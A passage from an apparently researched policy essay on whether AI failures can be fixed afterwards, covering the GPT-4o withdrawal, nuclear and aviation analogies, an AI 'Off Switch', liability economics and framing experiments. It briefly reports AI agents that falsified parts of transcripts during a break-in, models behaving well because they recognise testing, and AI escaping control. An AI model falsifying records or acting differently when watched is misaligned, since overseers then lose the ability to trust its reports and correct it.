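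Many people in Lai's study objected to the lack of choice itself, saying OpenAI had made the decision for them, and some called the choice of model a basic right. Lai argues that this turned individual complaints into a collective protest, but the data show only that the two kinds of language appeared together. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so they cannot show how ordinary ChatGPT users felt.

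OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026, and this time the withdrawal lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had brought GPT-4o back the previous August because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since changed its newer models in response, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

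In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the model's second and final withdrawal. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28 percent argued that it had no equivalent replacement. Only about 2 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. People who switched without trouble are unlikely to use a protest hashtag, so these figures are weak evidence about other users.

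In August, OpenAI gave users no notice and an unfamiliar replacement. By February, it had given them two weeks' notice and spent months adjusting the newer models, and most people had already switched to them. Any of these differences, or a change in the company's priorities, could explain why OpenAI did not reverse the second decision. But an emergency shutdown would be more like August, because a company that finds a dangerous fault may have no time to give notice or prepare a substitute.

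GPT-4o is an imperfect test of how people would react in an emergency. OpenAI presented the withdrawal as a product change, and users might accept losing a model much more readily if the company told them it was dangerous. But this model had drawn serious safety complaints. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* notes that several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI mention it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. This can happen without any scheming by the model, as long as users like it enough to put pressure on the company.

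OpenAI's January announcement retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. The API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, was unchanged for the time being. OpenAI removed one version of GPT-4o from the API four days after the model left ChatGPT. A user who read in the news that GPT-4o was gone could still have been using it through another company's product.

### What the nuclear comparison can and cannot do

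Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology for years, mostly to work out how governments should control it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with four problems, none of which is recovery from an accident: governing a powerful technology in its early years, managing rivalry between states, designing international institutions, and regulating safety within a country.

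The work on domestic safety comes closest to the reactor template. Some of its authors propose that AI developers should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. Others borrow nuclear rules for reporting incidents or for deciding who pays after a disaster. (A later section covers experiments on whether comparisons with nuclear accidents change people's policy views.)

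Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons to hold. Hatz accepts most of the differences:

- AI is software with many uses across the economy, and private companies lead its development.
- It changes faster than nuclear technology did, and experts and governments disagree more about the danger.
- Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.
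- Nothing in the nuclear field closely resembles the release of a trained model's weights.

The last difference matters most for an off switch. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, whereas a country that receives a reactor design must still build the reactor.

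Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because some of its uses do not require a close match. Researchers can borrow concepts from nuclear history, as they did with the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers deter each other through the threat of mutual destruction. It inspired a proposal in which rival states deter each other from racing towards superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary computers. Researchers can also learn from failures, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. Nuclear history can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of the bomb.

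This defence does not extend to using the reactor accident as a template for recovery. Someone who expects an AI failure to end with a shutdown is transferring the ending directly from reactors to AI, and Hatz agrees that this kind of transfer requires close similarity.

### Building the switch in advance

The control rods at Fukushima worked because engineers had designed and installed them long before the earthquake. Governments and companies could build a comparable way to shut down AI systems, and people who expect someone to switch off a failing system would then be right more often.

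*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an "Off Switch", a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and use around the world, for decades if necessary. It could have several levels, so that the response to human misuse could differ from the response to an AI system that had escaped control. Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt, but they argue that even people who do not share their fears should want the ability to stop.

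They admit that the precedents are limited. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they gave up less than they might by halting AI, which could bring large economic and military benefits. The computers used for dangerous AI also have many harmless uses, so inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones.

Many of the hard questions are about people and institutions. Barnett and Scher ask who should control the switch, and whether an American president would have the legal power to stop AI development tomorrow. A false alarm could be very expensive, while waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. A switch that worked worldwide would also be an attractive target for hackers, governments that wanted to disable their rivals' systems, or AI systems trying to shut down others.

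Some preparation would be useful even without agreement on these questions. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend stronger security for model weights, which would reduce the number of copies beyond a developer's reach. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy as AI agents become part of economic and social systems. Resilience here would mean that a hospital or bank could keep working after its model was switched off.

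Barnett and Scher also ask how widely AI models could spread before an Off Switch became unworkable, but they have no answer. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because it will get harder the longer governments wait.

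## When fixing failures afterwards is good enough

Someone who expects engineers to repair a failed AI system has a reason to care less about checks before release. The strength of that reason depends on how often repairs succeed and how much damage a failure does with and without them.

### What testing before release is worth

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require safety testing before companies release a certain kind of AI system. The decision depends on six quantities:

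- *p* is the chance of a serious failure without the testing, and *p′* is the chance with it.
- *c* is the cost of the testing, including any delay.
- *q* is the chance that people recover from a failure if one happens.
- *R* is the cost of a failure from which they recover.
- *D* is the cost of a failure from which they do not.

An average failure costs *qR* + (1 − *q*)*D*, and testing lowers the chance of a failure by *p* − *p′*. Testing therefore pays if

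(*p* − *p′*)[*qR* + (1 − *q*)*D*] > *c*

In an invented example, testing costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of failure from 5 percent to 2 percent. A failure costs $10 billion if recovery succeeds and $1,000 billion if it doesn't. If the chance of recovery is 99 percent, an average failure costs $19.9 billion, so testing saves 0.03 × 19.9, or about $0.6 billion, which is less than the testing costs. If the chance of recovery is 80 percent, an average failure costs $208 billion and testing saves about $6.2 billion. Two people who disagree only about whether the chance of recovery is 99 or 80 percent would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the law.

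The verdict changes when *q* is about 97.6 percent, so a person who puts recovery at 98 percent should oppose the testing and a person who puts it at 97 percent should support it. A survey that asked whether engineers would "probably" fix a failure could not tell these two people apart. The break-even point also moves with the cost of the worst outcome:

| Cost of an unrecovered failure | Testing pays if the chance of recovery is below |
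|---|---|
| 100 | 74.1% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

Testing is worthwhile even when recovery is certain if the loss from a recovered failure exceeds *c*/(*p* − *p′*), which is about 33 here. England's hospitals recovered from WannaCry, for example, but they still had to cancel thousands of appointments.

Governments can also spend money on improving recovery. In the example, raising *q* from 80 to 99 percent without testing would save 0.05 × 0.19 × 990, or about 9.4, which is more than the 6.2 that testing would save. Once recovery was that reliable, testing would no longer be worth its cost. An argument for better recovery can therefore be an argument against some kinds of oversight. But oversight rules can also improve recovery, for example by requiring developers to keep an older version of a model ready for a rollback.

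### What the model leaves out

The calculation covers a single failure and leaves out what people learn from it, which can make later failures less likely. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. If a failure causes a loss of 10 but teaches developers to avoid later losses of more than 10, people may end up better off than if it had not happened. Developers can also learn from testing, with smaller losses.

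The model also assumes that testing prevents recoverable and unrecoverable failures in equal proportion. With a recovery rate of 80 percent, the 5 percent chance of failure is made up of 4 percentage points of recoverable failures and 1 of unrecoverable failures. Testing removes 3 of these 5 points. If all 3 are recoverable, testing reduces the expected loss by only 0.3. If it removes the unrecoverable point and 2 recoverable ones, the reduction is 10.2. A test that catches rude answers but misses sabotage could therefore lower the overall failure rate substantially and still not be worthwhile.

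The model also doesn't allow for regulation that makes things worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same models. One weakness could then affect all of them. Under such a rule, *p′* could be higher than *p*.

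Regulation can also encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so companies cannot predict what they would have to pay if sued, and some useful products never reach the market. A safety standard set in advance can reduce that uncertainty, particularly if companies that meet it face smaller penalties or none.

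Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this kind of calculation. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash, from millions of earlier crashes, or the way a poker player calculates odds, from the rules of the game. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and sometimes it isn't even clear whether it would help or harm. Some people also object to restrictions on freedom regardless of the result.

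This is a strong objection to using the formula to set policy, but people still need a view about recovery. A person who opposes testing because "they would fix it" is assuming a high value of *q*, even if they never put a number on it.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The law can make a company careful without any official checking its product first. Liability rules require whoever causes harm to pay the victims afterwards, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm.

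The economist Steven Shavell, who helped to develop the standard theory of liability, explains it in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, so its own expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and it chooses that level of care. A court needs to know only how much harm occurred.

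Most accident law instead uses a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. The court then has to decide what the standard of care should have been, and Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in it. A company that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does.

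When should a government add safety regulation? Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations:

- **Who knows more about the risk.** Liability works better when companies understand the danger better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Whether the company could pay.** A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when the harm could exceed its assets.
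- **Whether victims would sue.** They may not know who harmed them, or the harm may be spread so thinly that no one bothers.
- **What each system costs to run.** Regulators have to be paid all the time, while courts are needed only after harm. Lawsuits are expensive, however, and by several estimates they use up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

The example above shows how much ability to pay can matter. Suppose the chance of recovery is 80 percent and the developer owns assets worth 20. A recovered failure costs the developer 10, and an unrecovered one costs it all 20. Testing saves the developer 0.03 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20), or 0.36, so it will not spend 1 on testing even though society would gain 6.2. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

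Courts can correct for victims who do not sue by raising the damages for those who do. If a company pays in only one case out of four, quadrupling the damages restores its incentive to prevent harm. But larger damages also make it more likely that the company cannot pay, so this remedy is least useful for the biggest failures.

Liability looks fairly well suited to the everyday harms of a chatbot hosted by a rich company, because the company knows its product better than any regulator and a victim knows whom to sue. Liability looks much weaker for a failure that spreads through many systems. Hugging Face could not say at first whose agents had attacked it, and the harm from a large failure could exceed any developer's assets. Jackson adds that insurers may struggle to set prices for AI risks, as they did for terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

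A government can use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that regulators know too little about each company's risks and that companies sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. Under those assumptions, either system can be better than the other, but using both is generally best.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

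The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies put too much effort into preventing harm and too little into being able to recover from it. He attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and people find the faults by using it. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay uncorrected.

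Wildavsky also objected that trying to guard against every possible harm uses up the resources a society would need to deal with the one it did not foresee, because the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened. In *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain what each strategy requires. To prevent a harm, people must know what it will be, how likely it is and what would stop it without making matters worse. To recover from a harm, they need things that are useful in almost any crisis, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations.

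Safety rules can therefore lead to deaths if they make people poorer. The article cites an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. The comparison is useful for judging rules that require heavy spending to remove tiny risks, but it is less relevant to a rare failure that could destroy the wealth and organisations needed for recovery.

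Wildavsky accepted that some harms call for prevention. The 1979 letter proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous ones and responding to the rest as they came. It favoured a variety of energy sources so that no single failure could cripple the supply, and Wildavsky would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky later held that resilience is usually the better strategy but that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

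Anyone who uses Wildavsky's argument to oppose AI oversight therefore has to show that AI failures are not among these exceptions. That is easier to show for a chatbot that gives bad recipes than for a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on.

### What air crash investigators need

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that became safe by studying its failures. In January 1954 a Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers, who did not know the cause, modified the parts they suspected. Flights resumed in March, and in April a second Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

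The Royal Navy raised much of the first aircraft from the seabed. Engineers in Farnborough, England, put the body of another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure, as happens when an airliner climbs and descends, until the metal cracked. They concluded that metal fatigue had destroyed the aircraft, and manufacturers designed later jets to resist it.

This kind of learning depends on three conditions. First, the people who will do the learning have to survive the losses. The Comet crashes killed everyone on board but left the investigators, the manufacturer and the rest of aviation intact. Second, investigators have to be able to recover the evidence. They had wreckage then, and now they also have flight recorders built to survive a crash. Third, the next case has to resemble the last one. Engineers could test another Comet because it had the same structure,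 and what they learned about fatigue applied to every pressurised aircraft.

AI failures have met the first condition so far. The second is less certain to hold, because software can alter its own records. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and the investigators could not question the main model. Flight recorders do not have this problem, because an aircraft does not try to mislead investigators. Jackson wants infrastructure operators to be able to work out quickly what happened after an AI incident, to prevent a repeat and regain the public's confidence.

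The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked. Lessons about monitoring or access controls will probably still apply to the new model, but a lesson about why the old one misbehaved may not.

The two Comet crashes also show the danger of resuming operations after a repair based on a guess, because the second plane crashed even though it had been modified after the first crash.

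### Degrees of lost control

Whether recovery is possible matters most after a loss of control, but policymakers disagree about whether "loss of control" implies a permanent loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the existing definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might regain control. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement by researchers, both describe a situation with no clear path to regaining it.

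Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead of one definition. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The last column of the table applies the cost model to each degree.

| Degree | Definition | What the cost model implies |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, and relatively easy to contain | Recovery is likely and cheap, so fixing it afterwards is often enough |
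| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, and difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Prevention can pay even if recovery is certain, because a recovered failure is so expensive |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Recovery is impossible, so only prevention helps |

The researchers based the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control on the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national. They describe their boundaries as inexact, and they used economic impact as a proxy for severity, though it measures some kinds of suffering poorly.

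Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system can access and what it is permitted to do. For example, a system that schedules maintenance at a power station may not need permission to change the station's settings. These limits are set before a failure, but they also make a failure smaller and easier to contain if one happens. They expect that society will eventually give AI systems enough access for a serious loss of control to be possible. Even a system with the right goals could then cause such a loss through an ordinary malfunction, so the researchers want emergency plans as well as testing.

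### Resilience as the main approach to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor apply an argument like Wildavsky's to AI. They expect AI to affect society over decades, as electricity did, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who list two approaches for before harm occurs (risk analysis and precaution) and two for afterwards (liability and resilience). Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI poorly, because developers and regulators cannot identify the risks until people use a system.

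One of their examples is a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made. The example shows how misleading a developer's own tests can be, but it is weaker evidence against testing in general, since an independent trial in a few hospitals might have revealed the fault before the tool went on sale.

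Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattack, all of which people have to set up before anything fails. They also support strict rules for AI in dangerous uses, such as medical devices. But they oppose restricting who may build or have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open weights.

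They acknowledge that some of their proposals are risky if their view of AI is wrong. Encouraging competition and open models would spread control widely, which helps if the main danger is people misusing AI, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

Jackson also emphasizes recovery, but from a gloomier starting point. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that each affects the next quickly and with no slack, a small fault spreads before anyone understands it. A university can usually absorb a mistake because it has spare time and other ways of getting things done, but a chemical plant may not be able to. Jackson expects AI agents to make systems that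 are already too complex and too fast even more so, and therefore expects "normal AI accidents".

Perrow's distinction helps predict where fixing failures afterwards will work, and people can add slack to a system. Jackson suggests limits on how many orders an agent can place in an hour, manual controls that still work when the AI fails, and data centres that can shut off one customer's system without stopping the others. A person who lets an agent manage their money could keep some in an account the agent cannot access.

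Jackson also argues that resilience can give a country an economic advantage. In a hypothetical example, one country gets advanced AI first, and a second gets it later but suffers 5 percent less damage from accidents. The second country eventually overtakes the first because small savings accumulate. This result depends on the assumption that costs are nearly as large as benefits, and Jackson does not try to estimate either. Jackson also sets aside extinction and other extreme outcomes, and says the paper is not an argument against prevention.

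### Failures that allow no second attempt

Other writers think the decision to rely on fixing failures afterwards should depend on the most extreme possible outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for threats to humanity's existence, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argue that people would have to succeed with superintelligent AI on the first real attempt, which engineers almost never do with a new technology.

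In a podcast interview, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligent system safe forever to writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more while it rewrote itself. He said people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance after extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his argument down into its premises.

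In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), the risk researcher Seth Baum compares AI with the plague in medieval Venice and with a hypothetical encounter with extraterrestrials. In Venice, both prevention and resilience could help, and Baum's summary of the paper notes that the quarantine of incoming ships counts as either. For AI, he suggests that adding resilience may achieve less than making the catastrophe less likely.

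Defenders of resilience have a good answer to Yampolskiy. No technology is guaranteed to stay safe forever, so demanding such a guarantee amounts to demanding prohibition, which is what Wildavsky meant by trial without error. They can also object to the arithmetic, because as *D* grows towards infinity, the formula justifies any precaution that reduces the risk even slightly, however expensive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations involving infinities tend to produce absurd conclusions.

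Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they think disaster is likely, so their argument does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. If the chance of failure is high enough, even a finite loss, if large, justifies a great deal of prevention. They can also accept that people learn a lot from small failures but deny that this prepares anyone for a system capable enough to resist correction.

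Narayanan and Kapoor's best response is that nobody would put an untried system in charge of anything important, because it would first have to work reliably where less was at stake. People would switch off and redesign a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly, long before they let it manage a factory.

This response has a weakness: a system might behave well in small matters because it recognises that people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard this as an engineering problem and think defenders have the advantage, because defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

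### The facts beneath the dispute

Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI mostly want the same things. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, and to identify where opposing arguments disagree. The arguments about existential risk included 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. About 40 percent of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26 percent were over what will happen, and only 11 percent were over values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts and may not voice every value they hold, though the researchers also tried to recover unstated premises.

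One of their comparisons sets Yampolskiy against Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ on three questions about the world:

- **Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?** LeCun expects it to. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
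- **Could many well-behaved AI systems limit the damage from a bad one?** LeCun imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other systems, much as a filter blocks spam.
- **Does the history of countermeasures apply?** LeCun points out that defences have followed every earlier technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replies that those defences came after failures that people survived.

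The Hugging Face break-in supports part of each view. Both companies survived and learned from it, which broadly fits the resilience argument. But it began in a test, where developers are supposed to find faults safely, and OpenAI's first repair had already failed. The engineers then had time to try again. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether engineers would have that time with a much more capable system.

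## Whether an analogy changes what policies people support

Few voters estimate the chance of recovering from an AI failure before forming an opinion on a law about AI testing. A comparison with a familiar disaster could give them a rough idea of that chance, and researchers can test whether it changes their opinion. In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same issue, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the descriptions caused it.

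Most of these experiments are about war, crime or nuclear power. They measure which policies people support, but rarely how people expect the problem to end.

### Old wars and new crises

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science undergraduates to recommend a response to an invented crisis in which a totalitarian country threatened a small democracy. Each description contained irrelevant details reminiscent of either the Second World War or the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version were more likely to recommend intervention.

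Experience may not protect people from this. Gilovich also had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The studies show that such an effect can happen, but their samples are too small to give a good estimate of its usual size. If it carries over to AI, a headline that calls a failure a "meltdown" could make readers think of nuclear reactors even if no one argues that the two are alike.

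*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports a much larger test, made up of three experiments with 4,444 Americans in total. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and what the president had decided to do. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants also read that the president had compared the invasion to the 1938 Munich agreement. Other scenarios used analogies to the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Bosnian War, the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War.

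| What participants believed | Average increase when the president used an analogy |
|---|---|
| The president chose the best strategy | 7.4 percentage points |
| The policy would succeed | 7.8 points |
| Its benefits would outweigh its costs | 5.8 points |
| The president had good qualities, such as competence | 14.2 points |
| The country had a moral duty to intervene | 4.6 points |

The analogies raised people's expectations that the policy would succeed, which is the closest thing here to expecting a recovery. But they improved the president's image twice as much. Because people were randomly assigned to read an analogy but not to hold either belief, it is hard to say which belief made them more confident in the decision.

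The study also compared the president's analogy with no justification at all. In the third experiment, some participants instead read that experts at the Defense and State Departments had recommended the policy. The expert recommendation worked about as well as the Munich analogy, and both gave people a reason to agree. An appeal to the president's "gut" was less effective than the analogy. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), therefore treats analogies as one persuasive device among many.

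The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no significant effect. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because the president used them to argue against overthrowing Iran's government, while participants judged a limited strike on its nuclear facilities. The analogies gave a reason to reject the first policy but none to support the second. Someone who compares AI to Fukushima could have the same difficulty, because the accident is alarming but doesn't by itself show whether AI needs testing, an off switch or better emergency plans.

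Blair and colleagues judge that, on balance, earlier research suggests analogies have weak effects or none on policy support, including the comparison between a government's budget and a household's. In Chile, comparing police brutality to repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

### Crime as a virus or a beast

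The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy come close to testing recovery templates. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people to imagine either a real virus infecting a city or a real beast preying on it, and to say how to solve the problem. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and slow its spread, such as by developing a vaccine or teaching residents better hygiene. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

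Discover's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* describes research in which participants read a report that called rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison either a virus or a beast. Of those who read the virus version, 56 percent proposed more law enforcement and 44 percent proposed social reforms. Those who read the beast version favoured enforcement more strongly. Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. When 485 participants marked the part of the report that had affected them most, only 15 marked the metaphor, and nearly everyone else chose the crime statistics.

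In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), a metaphor influenced people who could not remember it afterwards as much as those who could. It swayed Republicans less than Democrats or independents.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) later tried to repeat the result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They ran four experiments, adding a version that described crime simply as a "problem", and did not find the expected effect. Three of the four had too few participants to detect a small effect, with as few as 36 people in a group.

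The original researchers replied with new data in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). Participants chose among five policies, which researchers classed as enforcement or reform. Much of the disagreement was about one of them, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people rated this policy 59 on average in 2011, but a new sample rated it 37 in 2014.

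Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled data from 876 people across their new experiment and the other team's largest one. When neighbourhood watch was classed as enforcement, the virus metaphor appeared to increase support for enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. When it was classed as reform, 34.0 percent of those who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of those who read "virus". The new ratings justify classing it as reform, but the result is fragile because it reverses when that one answer changes category.

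A further experiment dropped the disputed option and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Sixty-one percent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a statistically significant effect because more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives weaker evidence, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twelve even if the metaphor had no effect.

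In the same experiment, the gap between the parties was almost three times as large as the gap between the metaphors, with 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats choosing patrols.

Experiments on AI could run into the same classification problem. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, is in force before any harm occurs but requires action only after something has gone wrong. A researcher who counted it as prevention might get a different result from one who counted it as repair, so it would be wise to ask participants which they consider it to be.

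### Fighting an illness

People often describe illness as a war, as when someone "battles" cancer. This metaphor implies effort and courage, but also the possibility of defeat. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites work by the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz that linked the metaphor to more fatalistic beliefs. People who think nothing they do will stop the disease have less reason to try to prevent it.

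This suggests that a hopeless analogy, as well as a reassuring one, might weaken support for prevention if people conclude that AI will escape control regardless of any law. The illness research doesn't show that people reason this way about AI, and the same metaphor has had other effects, including a more positive view of patients.

Ahrens and colleagues also describe several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. On average, metaphors were slightly more persuasive than literal language, but the results varied widely. In their own first experiment, 331 people read an invented newspaper article in favour of sending United Nations troops into a conflict. Different versions said the region risked being "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war, and none of these phrases described how the conflict would end. Average agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale was 5.65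 for the familiar metaphors, 5.36 for the unusual ones and 5.27 for the literal wording. Across this and two further experiments, with 301 and 608 people, the unusual metaphors influenced readers mostly indirectly, through how readers judged the writing.

### Naming past reactor accidents

After the Fukushima accident, anti-nuclear campaigners hung a banner in New York's Grand Central Station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant in New York State. The political scientist Jessica Boscarino tested whether comparisons like this work, in a study that appeared in the journal *Policy Sciences* in 2019. It used a survey of 2,544 US adults by the Marist Poll in August and December 2015, with four groups:

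- **No accident.** The pollsters went straight to the questions about nuclear power.
- **Fukushima alone.** People first heard a short description of the accident. It added that some people think the accident shows the dangers of nuclear power, while others still consider nuclear power a reliable domestic source of energy.
- **Fukushima and Chernobyl.** The description was the same but likened Fukushima to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.
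- **Fukushima and Three Mile Island.** The description likened Fukushima to the 1979 accident in Pennsylvania.

Overall, people who heard about a nuclear accident were no more likely to call nuclear power unsafe or to oppose it, whichever accident it was. Boscarino had expected the accidents to make people more negative, particularly Three Mile Island because it happened in the United States. People aged 45 or over, many of whom remembered the earlier accidents, reacted no differently from younger people. The reminders did make people slightly less likely to answer "unsure".

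This does not rule out a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, a comparison between people who heard about an accident and people who did not would reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points or more, but could easily miss one of 2 or 3 points.

The results differed by party. The percentages in the table come from a 2016 conference version of the study.

| Party | Called nuclear power safe, no accident named | Called it safe, accident named | Strongly supported it, no accident named | Strongly supported it, accident named |
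|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46.5% | 43.4% | 31.4% | 23.8% |
| Independents | 63.6% | 65.1% | 30.8% | 37.9% |
| Republicans | 64.5% | 75.1% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Only the differences among Republicans were statistically significant, and they were the opposite of what Boscarino had predicted. Hearing about a nuclear disaster apparently made Republicans more favourable to nuclear power.

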